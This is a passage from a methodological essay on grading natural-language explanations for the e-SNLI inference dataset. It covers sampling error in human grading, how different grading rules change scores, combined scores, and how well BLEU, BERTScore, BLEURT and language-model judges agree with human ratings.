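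Partial credit makes this an upper estimate of the sampling error. The variance of the grades is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Squaring leaves a grade of 0 or 1 unchanged but reduces a grade of 0.33 to 0.11, so partial grades lower the variance for the same average. If e-InferSent's 27.75 points came from 20 full marks, 15 half marks and one quarter mark, the margin would be about 9 points instead of 10. The real reduction is probably smaller, because only entailment explanations get partial credit.

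Other factors widen the margin of error. SNLI's workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption, and pairs that share a caption are not independent. Camburu and colleagues also graded the output of only one training run, and they did not report how well different graders would have agreed.

Differences between models are even harder to establish. If the attention model labelled about 82 pairs correctly, in line with its overall accuracy, the margin of error for comparing two independent samples is 15 points. The model's 30-point lead over e-InferSent is about twice that margin, but its 14.5-point lead over the version without attention falls just inside it.

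But the samples are not independent, because all the models explained the same 100 pairs. This helps the comparison, as the variance of a difference shows:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Some pairs are easy for any model to explain and others are hard, so the grades of two models, X and Y, tend to rise and fall together. Their covariance is then positive, and subtracting it removes the variation that comes from drawing easy or hard pairs. If the two models' grades had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would shrink from 15 points to about 10.6, and the benefit of attention would be statistically significant. Calculating the actual correlation would require each explanation's grade for the pairs that both models labelled correctly.

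A margin of error of 3 points would require grading explanations for about 970 pairs that the model labelled correctly. At e-InferSent's accuracy, getting that many would take about 1,150 test pairs. Few researchers have done this, presumably because it requires so much reading for every new model.

### Five lay graders and the rebuilt model

Kumar and Talukdar used the same first 100 pairs for NILE but changed the grading. Five people without expertise in language processing marked each explanation as correct or incorrect, with no partial credit. The same five also graded the explain-then-predict system that Kumar and Talukdar had rebuilt from GPT-2 and RoBERTa. This system labelled 77 pairs correctly. On average, a grader accepted 71.2 of those 77 explanations (92.47%), and all five accepted 59 (76.62%). Camburu and colleagues had reported 64.27% for the original system.

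The published counts also set a minimum for how many explanations a majority vote would have accepted. Five graders each judged the 77 explanations, and 29 of their 385 judgements were rejections. These fell on 18 explanations. Each of the 18 had at least one rejection, which leaves 11 to distribute among them. A majority needs three rejections, or two more per explanation, so at most five explanations could have been rejected by a majority. At least 72 of the 77 would therefore have been accepted.

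| System | Graders | How the grades combine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2018 | The researchers | Average with partial credit | 64.27% |
| Rebuilt, 2020 | Five lay graders | All five must accept | 76.62% |
| Rebuilt, 2020 | Five lay graders | Average of yes/no grades | 92.47% |
| Rebuilt, 2020 | Five lay graders | Majority must accept | At least 93.5% |

The bottom three rows come from the same judgements of the same explanations. Switching between unanimity and the average changes the score by 16 points, more than half of the 28-point gap between 64.27% and 92.47%.

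The rebuilt model probably wrote better explanations than the original. Its label accuracy was 86.2%, up from 81.7%, and GPT-2 could write fluent English before it was trained on e-SNLI. Three of the lay graders accepted only 47.2% of the same system's explanations on MultiNLI, so they were not accepting everything. Even the unanimous score is 12 points above the original model's score.

The new model may have contributed less than those 12 points. Five lay graders could all say yes to "three young men are people", which earned a third of a point in 2018, so requiring them to be unanimous may be the more lenient standard for entailment. Sampling error alone could also account for a gap of 12 points between two independent samples of this size. We can't tell from the available figures how many of the 28 points come from the model and how many from the grading. Having the same people grade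 both systems' explanations would separate the two, but Narang and colleagues could not include earlier systems in their human evaluation because they did not have those systems' explanations.

A study from another field gives an idea of how much scores can depend on the grader. For *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers graded the same 210 explanations that an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, gave of program code. One found 79.0% of them at least partly correct and the other 92.9%. They disagreed much less about GPT-5.4, rating 97.6% and 99.5% of its explanations fully correct. The choice of grader matters most when many explanations are flawed, as they were for the models of 2018.

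The first 100 pairs may be harder than average for some designs. The rebuilt system labelled 77 of them correctly, when its overall accuracy would suggest about 86, and a random sample of 100 would rarely be that far off. e-InferSent was also about four pairs below the number expected from its overall accuracy, but the full version of NILE, with 91 correct, was not below its expected number.

### A majority vote on WT5

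Narang and colleagues had crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk grade the explanations. Each rater saw the two sentences, the predicted label and the explanation, and answered whether the explanation supports the label. Five people rated each of 100 explanations, and an explanation counted as correct if at least three of them said yes. The pairs came in batches of ten with an extra question whose answer the researchers knew. If a rater got that question wrong, the researchers discarded that rater's answers for the batch and had someone else rate it.

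The largest WT5 model scored 90%, and the human-written reference explanations scored 78%. The margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the model's 12-point lead is probably real but could be small. These two scores are more comparable than most in this literature because the same procedure produced both. As on MultiNLI, though, the model could get credit for an explanation that argues for the wrong label.

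Narang and colleagues write that the results suggest a "human or super-human level" of explanation. The human baseline is a single explanation by a paid crowdworker. As with labels, a model trained on half a million examples may do better than an individual annotator. WT5 seems to have done better than the typical e-SNLI annotator, which is easier than doing better than a careful person.

The 78% is lower than the roughly 90% of the credit that Camburu and colleagues gave explanations from the same dataset, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The crowdworkers of Marasović and colleagues gave human explanations an average of 77.4 out of 100, close to the 78%, so lay graders are not always more lenient than researchers. Kumar and Talukdar's five graders may have been unusually generous, since by majority vote they accepted a larger share of the rebuilt system's explanations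 than graders accepted from the 11-billion-parameter WT5.

### Explanations by GPT-3 and by crowdworkers

Raters who compare two explanations of the same pair don't have to decide how good an explanation must be to count as correct. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, showed raters an explanation by GPT-3 and one from an existing dataset, and asked which they preferred. The datasets were e-SNLI and two sets of explanations for commonsense questions, CoS-E and ECQA. Three raters judged each of 250 random items per dataset. GPT-3 received the correct label and 8 to 24 worked examples, with explanations written by either the dataset's crowdworkers or the researchers.

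| Dataset | Who wrote the examples in the prompt | Preferred the dataset's explanation | Tie | Preferred GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Crowdworkers | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| e-SNLI | Researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |
| ECQA | Crowdworkers | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| ECQA | Researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| CoS-E | Crowdworkers | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |

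The paper's main finding is that people often prefer GPT-3's explanations to crowd-written ones. This is clearly true for CoS-E, where many of the human explanations are useless. On e-SNLI, raters preferred the human explanations with both kinds of GPT-3 prompt. Better examples in the prompt closed most of the gap, so the result depends on the prompt as well as the model. It also depends on the rater, since agreement on the two e-SNLI comparisons was only 0.3 and 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

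Wiegreffe and colleagues then had people rate single explanations on seven qualities. GPT-3's explanations for SNLI were more grammatical than the human ones but contained less new information and supported the label less well. All three raters found the explanation acceptable for only 31.5% of the pairs. When GPT-3 wrote four more explanations for each pair, 51.2% of the pairs had at least one that all three raters accepted, so it could often produce a good explanation even when its first one was not accepted.

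A second model, trained on the raters' judgements, chose one of five candidate explanations for each test pair. All three raters accepted its choice for 38.7% of pairs, compared with 14.7% for random choice and a ceiling of 52.4%. A version that read only the explanations, without the premise, hypothesis or label, reached 30.9%, so much of what raters reward is visible in the wording alone. Overall acceptability also correlated more strongly with grammar (0.31) than with new information (0.05).

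Models newer than GPT-3 do better in such comparisons. For *ChartQA-X* (2025), a dataset of explanations for questions about charts, five people chose between human and model-written explanations without knowing which was which, and preferred the model's in about 68 of 100 cases. No comparable result establishes whether this also holds for e-SNLI.

### Grading in 2025 and 2026

Human evaluation has become more elaborate since 2018, but the samples are still small. According to Abzianidze, papers that use e-SNLI for evaluation typically pick 50 to 100 explanations at random and compare them by hand with the system's, a method that is slow, unrepresentative and hard to replicate.

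Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used even fewer pairs in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, a study of quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits. For the human evaluation, 48 native English speakers rated explanations for 30 sampled e-SNLI items from 1 to 5 on trustworthiness and coherence, with at least two ratings each. Quantization lowered the ratings by up to 8.5%, which would be 0.34 points if the average were 4. If ratings typically differ by about a point between explanations, the margin of error on an average over 30 items is about 0.36 points. Using the same items for every model makes the comparison more precise than this suggests, but small differences between quantization methods would still be hard to detect.

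Wang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs*, still grade explanations only for correctly predicted items, citing Camburu and colleagues as a precedent. Their main task is to name the unstated relation between two sentences, such as contrast or cause, but they also tested their method on NLI. Two annotators scored each explanation out of 5, and a third scored it if the first two differed by more than two points. The final score was the average of the two closest scores, which hides some of the disagreement.

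Of the 5 points, 2 are for justifying the label, 2 for restating the input accurately and 1 for fluency. An explanation that restates both sentences in good English but gives no reason can thus score 3. The method's average of 4.26 on NLI would be possible even if a good share of the explanations justified the label only weakly. In the same study, a version of e-InferSent rebuilt from pretrained parts scored 1.71 on the discourse task, against 4.20 for the new method, although their label accuracies were almost the same. Wang and Wu attribute the low score to a poor fit between the two pretrained components. Newer parts alone therefore don't guarantee better explanations, a caveat that also applies to the rebuilt explain-then-predict system's 92.47%.

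Wiegreffe and colleagues warned that grading only correctly labelled items may overestimate the quality of explanations. They gave GPT-3 the correct label instead, because raters in pilot studies tended to mark down an explanation when they disagreed with the predicted label. Giving the label keeps every item in the sample, but the ratings then describe how well a model can justify a given answer, which may not be the answer it would have chosen.

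Researchers also disagree about who should grade the explanations. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) used graduate students with extensive knowledge of language processing, on the grounds that anonymous crowdworkers could not score explanations effectively. Experts may catch more logical errors, but lay readers are more like the people who would use the explanations.

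### What graders cannot see

A grader sees the sentences, the label and the explanation, but not how the model arrived at the label. Kumar and Talukdar's results show how much this conceals. They had people grade three systems that use the same explanation generators:

| System | How it chooses the label | Explanations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc version | A classifier that never receives the explanations | 90.44% |
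| NILE without negative examples | The explanations and the sentence pair | 91.82% |
| NILE | The same, after training to check the explanations' content | 90.55% |

When Kumar and Talukdar swapped explanations between pairs, label accuracy fell to 35.3% for NILE but only to 88.1% for the version without negative examples. The graders could not have noticed this difference, because the three systems output the same sentence whenever they choose the same label for a pair.

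GPT-3 poses a similar problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it could explain the correct answer about as well when it would have chosen a different answer as when it would have chosen the correct one. They advise against using such explanations in deployed systems until researchers understand this better.

Some rating instructions require people to judge what they cannot observe. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) report that human raters found their method's explanations less redundant and better overall. The instructions in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which also covers this method, have raters score coverage from 1 to 7. An explanation gets a middling score if it gives "a reason for the prediction, but not the main reason". Raters can work out the main reason the label is correct,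 but they cannot know the main reason the model predicted it.

Explanations can look more human while becoming less relevant to the prediction. *Lost in Interpretation* translated e-SNLI into four languages and had models explain their labels either in the input language or in English. When Qwen2.5-7B explained its labels for Bengali inputs in English instead of Bengali, the overlap between the words it cited as evidence and the human explanations rose from 0.375 to 0.507 on a scale from 0 to 1. But English explanations tended to cite words that mattered less to the model. For Hindi inputs, hiding the cited words changed the label 46% of the time when the explanation was in English and 72% of the time when it was in Hindi.

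Correct-at-100 also leaves out good arguments for wrong labels, such as e-InferSent's argument about the hooded men. These explanations are the most likely to mislead someone, and a person who uses the model to find out the label can't filter them out, because they don't already know the correct one.

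## Reading the four scores together

Camburu and colleagues reported all four scores for each of their three models:

| Model | Label accuracy | Perplexity | BLEU | Correct-at-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-InferSent (predict-then-explain) | 83.96% | 10.58 | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.59% | 8.95 | 24.14 | 49.80% |
| Explain-then-predict with attention | 81.71% | 6.10 | 27.58 | 64.27% |

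Label accuracy measures how often the model gives the right label, while the other three scores evaluate its explanations. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the annotators' wording, and BLEU measures how much the model's own wording overlaps with theirs. Correct-at-100 is the only score for which someone checked whether the explanation's argument holds.

The three explanation scores rank the models in the same order. e-InferSent has the highest label accuracy, although most of its explanations are wrong. Its lead of more than two points is too large to be explained by variation between training runs, since each model's accuracy varied by less than half a point.

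Attention raised correct-at-100 by 14.5 points but label accuracy by only 0.12, which is well within the variation between runs. This is surprising because the label classifier receives only the explanation, but it fits Kumar and Talukdar's objection that the classifier needs only the sentence pattern, which a false explanation can have too.

### Why three models do not validate BLEU

Three models can be ranked in six orders, so a score unrelated to quality would match the hand-graded order one time in six. A model does well on both perplexity and BLEU by learning how e-SNLI's annotators write, so the two scores don't confirm that order independently. The BLEU ranking also fails when it includes the annotators themselves, because they score below the best model.

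*e-ViL* (Kayser and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for models that explain their answers about images, provides a better test. One of its datasets is e-SNLI-VE, a version of e-SNLI with photographs as premises. Crowdworkers judged whether each explanation justifies the answer, choosing "yes" (scored as 1), "weak yes" (2/3), "weak no" (1/3) or "no" (0). Two of the models, RVT and e-UG, use GPT-2 to write explanations. RVT gives GPT-2 only the names of objects detected in the photograph, while e-UG gives it a much richer representation of the image.

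e-UG and RVT both had a BLEU score of 9.6, but the crowdworkers gave e-UG's explanations an average of 68.9 out of 100 and RVT's 59.4. A version of GPT-2 that received the hypothesis and the answer, but no information about the photograph that served as the premise, scored 9.5 on BLEU. A model can therefore match the annotators' wording about equally well without the premise.

### How the selection rule shapes the table

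Camburu and colleagues used two different criteria to select the three models. They kept the version of e-InferSent with the highest label accuracy on the validation set, out of 36 combinations of α and decoder size. For each of the two explain-then-predict models, they kept the version with the lowest validation perplexity.

Choosing by label accuracy may have been close to a random choice as far as the explanations are concerned. With 10,000 validation pairs, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of

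√(0.84 × 0.16/10,000) ≈ 0.0037,

or about 0.4 points. The chosen version beat InferSent without explanations by only 0.07 points. Other combinations probably came within a few tenths of a point too, and some of them may have written much better explanations.

The second NeurIPS (2018) reviewer was surprised that the authors selected the model with the best label score. In the draft, the chosen α appeared to be 0.9, the highest value tried, and the reviewer suspected that α = 1, which means no training on explanations, might have done better still. The published α of 0.6 falls inside the range tried, which removes that suspicion, but the reviewer's suggestion to optimise something other than the label score still makes sense.

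The models in the first two rows of the table differ in output order, training loss, decoder size and selection rule, so the 15-point difference in correct-at-100 is weak evidence that explaining first gives better explanations. The two explain-then-predict models are easier to compare because they share a loss, a selection rule and a decoder size. Apart from chance, the difference between their scores comes from attention.

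Selecting models by human grades would avoid the problem, but grading all 36 versions of e-InferSent would cost about $4,000, based on the $108 to $117 that Kayser and colleagues paid to evaluate one model on one dataset. A cheaper rule would be to choose the version with the lowest validation perplexity among those whose label accuracy is within the normal variation of the best.

### Whether better explanations cost accuracy

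The first NeurIPS reviewer saw a "huge tradeoff" between labelling well and explaining well. In the draft, the model with the better explanations apparently labelled only 67.75% of the pairs correctly. In the published table, explain-then-predict lowers labelling accuracy by a little over two points and raises the share of correct explanations by 15 to 30 points.

Kumar and Talukdar later compared their rebuilt explain-then-predict system with a post-hoc baseline, whose classifier never receives the explanations. They selected both by label accuracy on the validation set. The rebuilt system was again less accurate on labels, at 86.22% against 91.49%, but its advantage in explanations almost disappeared. Graders accepted 92.47% of its explanations for correctly labelled pairs and 90.44% of the baseline's. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from the design, in which all the information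 about the label has to pass through one generated sentence. Much of the 2018 gain in explanations may have come from training and selection. This evidence is only suggestive, because graders accepted over 90% of both systems' explanations, which leaves little room for a difference to appear, and the baseline also had a separate generator for each label.

In comparisons between other models, accuracy and explanation quality rise together. Yang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models with higher label accuracy also tended to write better explanations, according to an automatic rating. In *e-ViL*, e-UG had both the best label score and the best-rated explanations on all three datasets. Learning to explain did little harm to label accuracy there either. On e-SNLI-VE, it changed the accuracy of three models from 69.7% to 69.2%, from 71.4% to 73.7% and from 79.4% to 79.5%.

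These results don't rule out a trade-off between the two tasks. A stronger model is likely to be better at both, which would hide any conflict. A conflict would be easier to see among versions of one model that differ only in α, which sets how much training favours the label over the explanation. Camburu and colleagues trained such versions but published scores for only one, and left the trade-off to future work.

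### The correct-label filter

e-InferSent's published score of 34.68% is the percentage of correct explanations among only the pairs it labelled correctly. Counting all 100 pairs would lower the score to 27.75%. The first NeurIPS reviewer was initially unsure which of the two percentages the draft reported.

This choice of denominator can reverse a ranking, as it does for the two systems that Kumar and Talukdar compared:

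| System | Correct labels (of 100) | Correct explanations | Share of correctly labelled pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain-then-predict, rebuilt | 77 | 71.2 | 92.47% | 71.2% |
| Post-hoc baseline | 90 | 81.4 | 90.44% | 81.4% |

Of the ten systems graded, the rebuilt explain-then-predict system has the highest share of correct explanations among its correctly labelled pairs, but the smallest number of correct explanations.

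A system's score under the filter can fall just because it labels more pairs correctly. Suppose the post-hoc baseline got the same 77 labels right as the other system, plus 13 more, and explained those 77 pairs exactly as well. It would then have 10.2 correct explanations for the 13 extra pairs, or 78%, which would lower its overall share by two points even though it explained no pair worse than the other system did. The lower rate on the extra pairs would be unsurprising, since pairs that are hard to label are probably hard to explain too.

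Counting all 100 pairs has the opposite weakness, because the result mostly reflects label accuracy. Across the ten systems, the filtered shares lie between 90.3% and 92.5%, while the totals range from 71.2 to 82.4.

For their benchmark, Kayser and colleagues shuffled each test set and graded the first 300 items that each model answered correctly. This gives every model an equally large sample, but a weak model's sample may contain easier items. They decided against grading only the pairs that every model labelled correctly, because future models might get different items right and the sample would be biased towards questions that the weakest model can answer. When comparing two systems, the pairs that both labelled correctly are still worth reporting separately, because any difference on them cannot come from one system having had easier pairs.

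### A combined score

Kayser and colleagues combine the two kinds of performance in one number:

S_O = S_T × S_E

S_T is the score on the task, which for inference is label accuracy, and S_E is the average grade of the explanations whose label is correct. If a model labels n of N pairs correctly and its explanations of those pairs get the grades g_1 to g_n, then

S_O = (n/N) × (g_1 + … + g_n)/n = (g_1 + … + g_n)/N.

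S_O is therefore the average grade over all pairs, with a grade of 0 wherever the label is wrong. It is meant to stop a model that labels pairs poorly from scoring well by writing a few good explanations.

On e-SNLI-VE, this changes the order of the models. PJ-X and FME in the table are older designs that write explanations with an LSTM.

| Model | S_T | S_E | S_O |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 69.2 | 59.6 | 41.2 |
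| RVT | 72.0 | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| FME | 73.7 | 58.5 | 43.1 |
| e-UG | 79.5 | 68.9 | 54.8 |

PJ-X scores higher than RVT and FME on S_E but lower than both on S_O. The three S_E values are so close that label accuracy determines the order on S_O.

For the models of 2018, the combined scores are:

- e-InferSent: 0.8396 × 0.3468 ≈ 0.29
- Explain-then-predict: 0.8159 × 0.4980 ≈ 0.41
- Explain-then-predict with attention: 0.8171 × 0.6427 ≈ 0.53

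e-InferSent's higher accuracy hardly helps it. Even with every label correct, it would reach only 0.35 unless its explanations improved.

These products combine label accuracy on the whole test set with grades from the first 100 pairs. Using only those 100 pairs for both lowers e-InferSent's score slightly, from 0.29 to 0.28, but affects Kumar and Talukdar's two systems more. Explain-then-predict falls from 0.80 to 0.71 and the baseline from 0.83 to 0.81, so the gap between them widens from three points to ten. This is mostly because the rebuilt explain-then-predict system did unusually badly on the labels of the first 100 pairs.

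A single product also hides which part of the task a model fails at. A model with 90% label accuracy and 50% correct explanations gets 0.45, and so does one with 50% label accuracy and 90% correct explanations. The first is much better for someone who mainly needs the label.

### Explanations of wrong labels

S_O gives no credit for explaining a wrong label. Kayser and colleagues call this a simplified scenario that they assume "for now". The pair about the three hooded men, where the dataset labels the hypothesis that they pose for a picture as entailment, is an example of what this simplification leaves out.

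The explain-then-predict model without attention chose entailment and got 0.33 for the explanation "three young men are people". The other two models chose neutral and got 0. Only the attention model's explanation addressed the difficult question, which is whether standing in the street and facing the camera amounts to posing. Its answer was no, but it also described the men as "in camouflage", which the premise does not mention. In the thesis, Camburu attributes the 0 to this mistake, although the wrong label would have excluded the explanation from correct-at-100 anyway. e-InferSent also got 0, even though it made no such mistake and Camburu calls its explanation otherwise correct in itself.

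A score of 0 is especially harsh where the label is debatable. When three of the *e-ViL* researchers independently labelled 100 e-SNLI-VE pairs, all three agreed on only 54. They often disagreed about emotions, matters of taste and vague expressions such as "many people". Whether someone facing a camera is posing seems to be a similar judgement.

The benchmark also discards a rater's grades for any item whose question the rater answered incorrectly. If the benchmark included the hooded men pair, it would discard the grades of any rater who considered the pair neutral. This rule ensures that raters have understood the question, but it also removes some of the people who might defend a model's answer when it is marked wrong.

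The assumption could affect only part of the ranking of the 2018 models. If all 20 of e-InferSent's explanations for wrongly labelled pairs had earned full marks for supporting their labels, its score on the first 100 pairs would rise from 0.28 to 0.48. It would then rank above the simpler explain-then-predict model if that model's score stayed at 0.41, but still below the attention model, which scored 0.53.

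The value of a good argument for a wrong label depends on who uses it. It can mislead a person who relies on the label, so even a score of 0 could be too high. But a developer looking for faults might learn from it. For example, e-InferSent's argument mentions the street but not the camera, which suggests that the model lost that detail, though the explanation alone can't prove it. Narang and colleagues asked raters whether an explanation supports the predicted label, which works for both right and wrong labels. Reporting the answers separately for right and wrong labels would keep good arguments for wrong labels from raising the main score.

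### What to report

Besides the four scores, a paper on a model that explains its labels should give:

- **The selection rule**, and if possible the scores of the version that another rule would have chosen.
- **The counts behind the percentages**: how many pairs people graded, how many of those had the correct label, and how many points the explanations earned. Camburu and colleagues gave the number of correct labels for e-InferSent but not for the other two models.
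- **A separate grade for explanations of wrong labels**, judged by how well they support the predicted label.
- **The grade that the same people gave human-written explanations.** On e-SNLI-VE this was 76.2, which puts e-UG's 68.9 in perspective.
- **The explanations themselves, with their individual grades**, so that other researchers can compare a new model on the pairs that both models labelled correctly.

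## Automatic graders proposed in place of BLEU

Grading by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for an automatic grader that works better than BLEU. They have tried looser measures of similarity to a reference explanation, language models that grade explanations, and logic programs that test whether an explanation's argument holds.

### Looser similarity to a reference

METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie introduced for machine translation in 2005, matches single words instead of word sequences. Two words match if they are identical, share a stem or are synonyms. Let P be the share of generated words that match a word in the reference, and R the share of reference words that match a generated one. The score is

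METEOR = 10PR/(R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 (c/m)³),

where m is the number of matched words and c is the number of unbroken runs they form. The first factor depends mostly on R, so leaving words out costs more than adding them. The second lowers the score by up to half when the matched words are scattered.

The explanation "A woman is not necessarily a mother" shares three words ("woman", "not" and "mother") with the reference "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", so precision P = 3/7 and recall R = 3/11. None of the matched words are adjacent, so the number of chunks c and the number of matched words m are both 3, and the score is 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14. This is better than the 0 that BLEU gave this valid explanation. But the false explanation "Child does imply daughter and woman does imply mother" scores 0.82, and the irrelevant one about dogs and cats scores 0.81.

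*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaced word matching with a comparison of vectors. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns each token into a vector that depends on the sentence around it. The program matches each token in the reference to the most similar token in the generated text, and the average of these similarities is the recall R. It then matches each generated token to the most similar reference token, and the average of those similarities is the precision P. The final score is 2PR/(P + R) (*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, 2023).

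This gives credit for near-synonyms that no dictionary lists, but a missing "not" still lowers the score only slightly. Suppose every word of the false swing explanation had a perfect match in the reference, and the two reference words missing from the explanation had no match. Then P = 1, R = 9/11 and the score is 0.90.

Learned metrics go a step further and train a model to predict the ratings people would give. *BLEURT* (2020) is the best-known example. *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) describes its training in three steps:

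1. Start from BERT with its ordinary pretraining.
2. Train it on Wikipedia sentences paired with altered copies, in which a program has replaced words, dropped words or translated the sentence into another language and back. The model learns to predict several things about each pair, including its BLEU score, its BERTScore and whether one sentence entails the other.
3. Fine-tune it on data from the task at hand, such as human ratings of translations.

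Training a metric to predict entailment should make it more sensitive to a missing "not". However, BLEURT's developers tested it on translations and on descriptions of structured data. Unlike a good explanation, a good text of either kind has to say what the reference says.

### How well the metrics agree with people

*e-ViL* compared ten automatic metrics with its crowdworkers' grades. Four models each explained 300 correctly answered items from each of three datasets, giving 3,600 explanations. The comparison excluded 34 of these because all three raters had answered the underlying question wrongly, which left 3,566. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and the average human grade. This correlation compares how the two rank the explanations and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning the rankings are unrelated.

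| Metric | e-SNLI-VE | All three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (sequences of up to four words) | 0.139 | 0.216 |
| METEOR | 0.186 | 0.288 |
| BERTScore | 0.189 | 0.293 |
| BLEURT | 0.208 | 0.248 |

BERTScore and METEOR did best overall, and BLEURT did best on e-SNLI-VE. With about 1,200 explanations per dataset, the margin of error on each coefficient is roughly 0.06, so BLEURT's lead over the other two on e-SNLI-VE could be due to chance. All the correlations are weak. Even a correlation of 0.208 means the metric accounts for about 4% of the variation in how people ranked the explanations.

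Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie found a similar ordering in 2021 for explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other. BERTScore and BLEURT agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did.

An example from *e-ViL* shows why comparing words more loosely doesn't help much. The photograph shows people on a street, and the hypothesis is that they are flying kites at the beach. The reference explanation reads "construction site is different from the beach." The best model wrote "People cannot be flying kites while they are standing on a street." This is a fair reason for the contradiction, but it shares no words with the reference, and few of its words are even closely related to any in the reference. METEOR and BERTScore can detect the same reason in other words, but they can't detect that a different reason is just as good.

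The correlations measured on e-SNLI-VE may not hold exactly for e-SNLI, because the premise in e-SNLI-VE is a photograph. Raters marked about 21% of the explanations on that dataset as untrue to the image, an error that a metric can't detect if it compares only two texts. These metrics don't receive the premise in e-SNLI either, but a model that reads a caption presumably misdescribes the scene less often than one that interprets a photograph. Disagreement among the raters also lowers the correlations, so the metrics cause only part of the shortfall.

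A metric that correlates weakly with human grades can still be of some use, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of test items. *e-ViL* itself chose its models' settings using a combination of BERTScore, METEOR and three other metrics, because human grading would have cost too much. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, though. A metric that favours models that copy the annotators' style will do so on a test set of any size.

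### Language models as judges

A judge model typically receives the premise, hypothesis, label and explanation, with instructions and a rating scale. It needs no reference explanation, so it can give credit to an explanation saying the woman at the swing might be an aunt, even if no annotator thought of that. But it has to interpret the pair itself. If its own label would differ from the given one, as GPT-4.1's did for about one SNLI pair in six, it may give a good explanation a low score, as human raters tend to when they disagree with a label.

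In their study of quantization, Wang and colleagues had three models rate the trustworthiness and coherence of e-SNLI explanations that people had also rated on both qualities. The trustworthiness ratings from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B were strongly correlated (0.86), but Gemma3-27B's were unrelated to those of either model (0.01 and −0.09). On coherence, all three models' ratings agreed moderately or strongly. Trustworthiness is vague, so the models may have applied different criteria when rating it.

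None of the judges' ratings correlated significantly with human ratings. The highest correlation was 0.498 (p = 0.100), for GPT-OSS-120B on coherence. Those two numbers fit a sample of about 12 data points, so Wang and colleagues presumably compared averages for different models and settings rather than individual explanations. With so few points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.8. The result is weak evidence against the judges, but it doesn't support replacing people with them. It also shows that agreement between two judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people.

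Neither quality is the same as correctness. "Every woman is a mother, so the woman is a mother" is coherent, but its premise is false. A narrower question may suit a judge better, and *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) uses one. Models receive pairs of sentences from MultiNLI that seem to contradict each other and have to write an explanation that makes them compatible. If an adult holds a stick and then walks away empty-handed, for example, the explanation could be that the adult put the stick down first. The judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, gets an ordinary NLI prompt and labels how the sentences relate, rather than rating the explanation's quality.

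The researchers tested their judge before they used it. They chose it by its performance on ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each pair, so the standard included how divided people were. They then gave it explanations designed to fool it, some written by hand and some by a language model, and it rejected almost all of them. This is stronger evidence than exists for most judges, although rejecting bad explanations doesn't prove that a judge accepts all the good ones. The task also tests a different skill from e-SNLI's, since the explanation has to remove a contradiction instead of justifying it.

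Results from other fields are mixed. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026) compared several models' judgments with a legal expert's on passages meant to justify court decisions. Some models reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.2 to 0.4, which is usually called fair. This result is uncertain because the study used only 30 documents, and the models often disagreed with each other about the same document. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) found model judges useful but not ready to replace people, partly because their systematic biases differ from human ones.

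One such bias is a preference for length. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took chatbot answers that contained a list and padded them with a reworded copy of the same list. Two of the three judge models usually preferred the padded answer, while the third, GPT-4, rarely did. The researchers also saw signs that some judges favour their own answers, but had too little data to be sure. Today's judges are much stronger than those of 2023, so the size of these effects will have changed.

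On e-SNLI, either bias would distort comparisons between models and people. The annotators wrote short sentences in a few set patterns, whereas a prompted language model tends to write more, in a style closer to the judge's. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that human raters reward style too. Anyone who uses a judge on e-SNLI can easily check for this by altering good explanations. Removing a "not" or swapping explanations between pairs should lower the grade a lot, and padding an explanation by repeating the premise should not raise it.

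### Testing an explanation as a logical argument

Logical checking asks a stricter question than a judge's rating scale does. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever everything it assumes is true. For an entailment pair, the premise and the explanation are the assumptions and the hypothesis is the conclusion. In symbols, with p for the premise, E for the explanation and h for the hypothesis, the test is whether

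p ∪ E ⊨ h.

One e-SNLI premise describes a smiling woman playing the violin in front of a turquoise background. The hypothesis is "A woman is playing an instrument" and the explanation is "A violin is an instrument." In logic, leaving out the smile and the background, they become:

- **Premise:** ∃e ∃w ∃v (Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, w) ∧ Woman(w) ∧ Patient(e, v) ∧ Violin(v))
- **Explanation:** ∀v (Violin(v) → Instrument(v))
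- **Hypothesis:** ∃e ∃w ∃v (Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, w) ∧ Woman(w) ∧ Patient(e, v) ∧ Instrument(v))

The variable e stands for the event of playing. The woman is the agent of that event, and the thing she plays is the patient. The premise alone doesn't entail the hypothesis, because it doesn't connect violins with instruments. The explanation adds that link, which makes the argument valid.

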